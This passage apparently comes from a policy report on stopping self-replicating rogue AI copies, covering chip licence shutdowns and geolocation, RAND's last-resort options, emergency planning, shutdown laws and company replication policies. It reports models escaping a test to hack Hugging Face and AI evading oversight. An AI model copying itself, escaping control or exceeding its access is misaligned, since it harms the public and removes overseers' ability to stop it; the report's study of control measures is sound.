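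Changes to the software built into existing types of chip might come sooner. In a scheme that Ansari attributes to RAND, a chip whose licence expired would fall to 1% of its normal performance. A model that usually writes 50 tokens a second would then write one every two seconds, not much faster than Zhou and Freeman's television boxes. Intel already uses similar technology commercially, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

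Another proposal would establish where a chip is without stopping it. A server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The network would help an authority find missing chips, but it would not help find a copy running on a chip that is where it should be.

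Petrie aims to prevent anyone from unlocking 10,000 chips or more, even with a secret budget of a billion dollars. A tamperer would have to disable most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the circuits around them. That could make large-scale theft pointless, but someone who had stolen the assumed 5-trillion-weight model would need only 63 working chips to run it. Ansari argues that governments should aim for hardware that shows inspectors when somebody has tried to break it, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than expect hardware that nobody can break. This approach works only where the government lets inspectors in.

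The power to withhold licences could itself do great harm. Anyone who stole the secret key could approve any chip, and anyone who destroyed every copy of it would disable the chips for good. Petrie proposes backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and a requirement that several parties sign together. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists other open questions, such as which institution should be in charge and how to prevent a misaligned AI from using the system to shut off other AIs.

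Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shutdown is political, because many states would refuse to depend on chips that a rival could disable. Sharing control among governments helps, but the voting rule matters more than it would for an ordinary switch. If five governments must all sign each renewal that keeps the chips running, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing. If one signature is enough, any one government can keep them running against the wishes of the other four. If three signatures are required, it takes three governments either to keep the chips running or to stop them.

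## Emergency plans and legal duties to shut an AI down

Once copies are running on strangers' machines in many countries, a government can't stop them all by contacting one owner, so it might look for a measure that acts on every machine at once. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three such measures for RAND. He chose measures that have worldwide reach and that the United States could start alone at short notice. He assumed an AI so dangerous that enormous damage might be acceptable to stop it, and he left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

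### Three last resorts

The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear explosion in space sends out a burst of energy that induces high voltages in wires on the ground, which can destroy attached electronics. The pulse is close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with gaps between them for the atmosphere to recover.

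Even an electromagnetic pulse might not stop the AI. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, and Vermeer suspects that large data centres are well shielded. An AI with a backup on a protected machine could recover, while the attack could cripple the power grid and the communications that people need to respond. Other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like a first strike and might retaliate. If officials know which sites to target, Vermeer thinks cutting power to those sites would probably be better than using a pulse.

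A worldwide internet shutdown would aim to stop copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to attempt it:

- The largest network operators could stop directing traffic to one another. Most of them are probably outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act together.
- The 12 organisations behind the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, could switch those servers off. Nine of the 12 have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies of the directory would keep many lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI may not need the names at all.
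- Engineers could disconnect the exchanges where networks meet, along with the undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and more than 600 existing or planned cables, besides satellites and private links. Vermeer considers a complete disconnection physically impossible in the time available.

As with any disconnection, self-contained copies would keep running, but they could spread only to machines on the same local network. This limit would change the earlier arithmetic considerably. If a million copies last ten days on average and cannot reproduce, about 50,000 are left after 30 days.

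But shutting down the internet would also hinder the people removing the copies. A manufacturer could not send an update to its television boxes, and police forces would need another way to coordinate. If slower removal meant that copies lasted 60 days each, about 600,000 would still be running after 30 days. The shutdown would also disrupt payments, public safety, traffic control and industrial plants.

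Vermeer's remaining option is to use other software against the rogue AI. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would spread to the same machines as the AI and use up the computing power it needs. Another, hunter/killer AI, would find copies and delete them. Police did something similar when they uninstalled the Emotet malware, but they already controlled its servers, while a hunter would have to get into each machine by itself.

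A hunter AI could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the computing power it could seize. But the hunter would be hard to control. Strict limits might leave it too weak to win, and without them it could go rogue too. Vermeer still considers software more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, though he calls this approach highly speculative.

He concludes that existing tools may offer no effective answer to an AI that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention more important. He describes the analysis as preliminary, and it covers only what one country could do in a hurry. Governments that had planned together could carry out many local shutdowns at once, with far less damage.

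### Recognising an emergency

Emergency plans would have to define when an emergency begins. In another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend agreed detection criteria, escalation procedures that developers practise regularly, and channels for employees to report problems. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

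RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who was responsible emerged as a key need, because the international response depended on it. A foreign government might be the most useful partner in shutting down agents that had escaped from one of its companies, but asking for its help would be useless if it had launched them itself.

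### Halting large computing sites

Some researchers want governments to be able to stop frontier AI work everywhere before copies spread. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* uses "Halt" for a worldwide moratorium and "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to impose one. Governments could build the Off Switch without first agreeing to use it.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that a system for halting such activities might include. The three researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. They judge that 15 of the measures face no technological hurdle, 12 need significant work, and eight lack a working prototype.

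Controls at data centres, including switches that turn chips off, are among the most ready measures. Controls on consumer computers are among the least ready, as is location tracking built into chips, which would help authorities find hardware that has left known sites. Governments could therefore set up a way to halt AI at large sites fairly soon, but would have much more trouble stopping copies on people's home computers.

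Barnett and colleagues propose two plans. In the first, governments would act only after AI had caused substantial harm. They would deal with the emergency, then monitor computing power worldwide and either shut chips off or let them run only approved work. The second plan would stop the production of new AI chips. A few dozen advanced factories make them, and rival governments could check from outside that a factory had closed. This plan would leave existing chips running, so it depends on acting early. The paper cites forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

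The authors accept that a halt would delay some of the benefits of AI and greatly expand international authority over its development. The measures they list include tracking key researchers and monitoring their computers, because better algorithms can produce the same capability with fewer chips. They argue that controlling dangerous AI after its release would require even more intrusive measures, if it were possible at all.

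A government might also refuse to stop unless it could be sure that its rivals had stopped. For this reason, a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, which the paper also assesses, relies on deterrence, with states threatening to sabotage one another's most dangerous projects.

Agreements and deterrence do little about copies that have already left the data centres. In the pessimistic case, where copies have spread across home computers or a botnet, Barnett and colleagues say finding them all could be "effectively impossible". They suggest researching last resorts, including shutting down parts of the power grid, electromagnetic weapons and widespread cyberattacks, but Vermeer found serious problems with two of these. A halt could even hinder the search, since an AI used to hunt down the copies would need the data centres that the halt had closed.

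### What the law requires

Few laws or bills address the ability to stop an AI, and those that do apply mainly to systems a company runs itself.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Duty or power to stop an AI | Copies on other people's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Developers must be able to carry out a "full shutdown" | Excluded if the developer does not control them |
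| California's SB 53 | Signed in 2025 | No shutdown duty | Some incidents must be reported |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Enacted in 2024 | Human overseers must be able to halt the system | Not covered, unless the copy is itself part of such a system |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary | Signatories must assess and reduce the risk of losing control | Prevention and reporting only |
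| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | In committee | Large providers must be able to stop their models | No provision for them |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills (US) | Not enacted | Government could block dangerous models | A block on release does not stop copies already running |

SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of every copy and modified version that the developer controlled. Limiting the definition to what the developer controlled spared developers a duty they could not fulfil, but it excluded the copies that are hardest to stop, which are those made from stolen weights or downloaded open weights.

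The bill would also have required cloud providers to be able to shut down a customer's computing resources, but only if the customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model. Someone renting a single accelerator to run a copy would have been far below that level. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

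SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, relies on disclosure instead. Large developers must publish their approach to catastrophic risk, including how they protect weights and respond to incidents. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of weights and loss of control both count as critical safety incidents if they lead to death or injury. A copy's escape might not count if the AI did not deceive its developer and the copy has not hurt anyone.

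The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and running critical infrastructure. The duty depends on what the system is used for, so it would not normally cover the software company's coding agent. It also works only if the operator obeys the law, so it does not help when a criminal runs a copy on hijacked machines.

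The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the code of practice sets out one way to comply with them. The code defines loss of control partly as humans losing the ability to shut a model down, and names self-replication as a possible source of that risk. Signatories must protect their weights against theft, including by the model itself. If weights leak in a serious security breach, signatories have five days to report it. The European Commission can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. The provider could stop serving the model to customers, but could not recall copies of the weights stored on other people's machines.

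Reporting deadlines are long compared with how quickly an AI could replicate. A population of copies that doubles every three days grows about threefold in five days and 32-fold in 15.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, comes closer than any other bill to a general shutdown duty. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still before the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new Congress meets in January.

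The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that sell access to an AI system if training it used more than $100 million of computing power and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down.

After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Disobeying could cost $20 million a day. For a company that only just met the revenue threshold, that is nearly 15 times its average daily revenue from the system.

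The bill does not address copies that other people run. A company must be able to stop inference of its own "covered technology", but it is unclear whether a stolen copy still counts as the company's. If it does, the company must be able to stop the copy but gets no new power over the machine running it. The Secretary's orders apply only to covered companies, so they could not make an ordinary hosting firm delete a VM or a family unplug a television box.

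The cost threshold also excludes many of the models most able to spread. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token of text. Training a model with 27 billion weights on 36 trillion tokens would therefore take about four million hours on an accelerator doing 400 trillion calculations a second. At the prices Air and colleagues give for the more powerful chips, this would cost between $10 million and $16 million.

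In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), published by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu supports his own case for urgency by pointing to unauthorised hacks by "advanced closed-weight models". Yet the bill might not have covered the best-known of these, the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast notes that the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems not offered to others. Lawyers could argue that the testing exclusion ended when the models got out, because the bill defines red-teaming, one form of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. The exclusion for systems not offered to others would still be an obstacle.

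A company that receives a shutdown order must also preserve the model's weights. Investigators would need the weights to find out what went wrong, but anyone who later obtained them could start the model again.

### Who decides, and on what grounds

The US government has already in effect switched off frontier models without a kill-switch law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so the order led to a worldwide shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Roll Call (2026) describes the block as temporary.

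The order worked because customers reached those models through Anthropic, so it could not have stopped a self-contained copy. Small Wars Journal summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that no coherent legal framework defines when the government may use this power or what standard it must meet.

Lieu and Moran's bill would supply part of such a framework, since it names the official who decides and gives the company a right of appeal. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that kill-switch proposals still leave it dangerously unclear who acts, what they shut off and when they would be justified. The bill's definition of loss of control partly supports this criticism. It includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which could describe a fairly ordinary malfunction.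 The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, but the Secretary would be the first to judge whether it was.

The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes the broader objection that a mandatory switch would cause disaster. A switch does create a new target, because a hacker who took control of it could cut off every hospital and business that relied on the model. The bill directs the Secretary to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version. Those steps reduce the damage from a mistaken order, but they don't protect the switch from hackers.

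Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the three other main bills before Congress would instead each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which could keep a dangerous model from reaching customers. But an unreleased model can still escape from its developer, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

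### Autonomous replication in company policies

Companies also set their own rules, and the largest have given autonomous replication less weight over time. At Anthropic, this capability once triggered AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, a package of stricter security and limits on use. In 2024, Anthropic made autonomous replication a checkpoint, so it still called for closer examination but no longer required those safeguards. In 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds.

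That last change probably had little practical effect. Anthropic had already been applying ASL-3 safeguards to its leading models since May 2025 because of concern about chemical and biological weapons. It has also kept studying replication, as its work on household devices shows. But if the concern about weapons eased, Anthropic could drop the safeguards, because its policy no longer makes replication a separate reason to keep them.

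The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework moved autonomous replication to a category for further research because OpenAI judged that the risk did not yet meet all five of its general criteria. OpenAI tracks a capability, and makes release depend on safeguards, only if the potential harm is plausible, measurable, severe, substantially greater than existing technology allows, and either sudden or impossible to remedy.

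There is a reasonable argument for this. Copying does harm only through what the copies do. A model that could seize thousands of machines would also be a skilled hacker, and OpenAI still tracks hacking ability. Tracking it would catch an agent that spreads by breaking into machines, but might miss one that copies itself with a company login, which takes no hacking skill.

The evidence on two of the tests has also changed since April 2025. Air and colleagues have measured complete replications, including the break-in, and Vermeer's assessment suggests that worldwide spread could be very hard to remedy. Somani and colleagues list autonomous replication among the warning signs that an AI might evade human oversight. Barnett and colleagues use it as their example of an ability that should trigger a required response, such as halting development.

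Scribner reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These could shut down a system before an employee reads the alert, but only if OpenAI runs that system. Both companies have signed the EU code of practice, so they have to assess the risk of losing control of their models, including through self-replication, even where their own thresholds leave it out.
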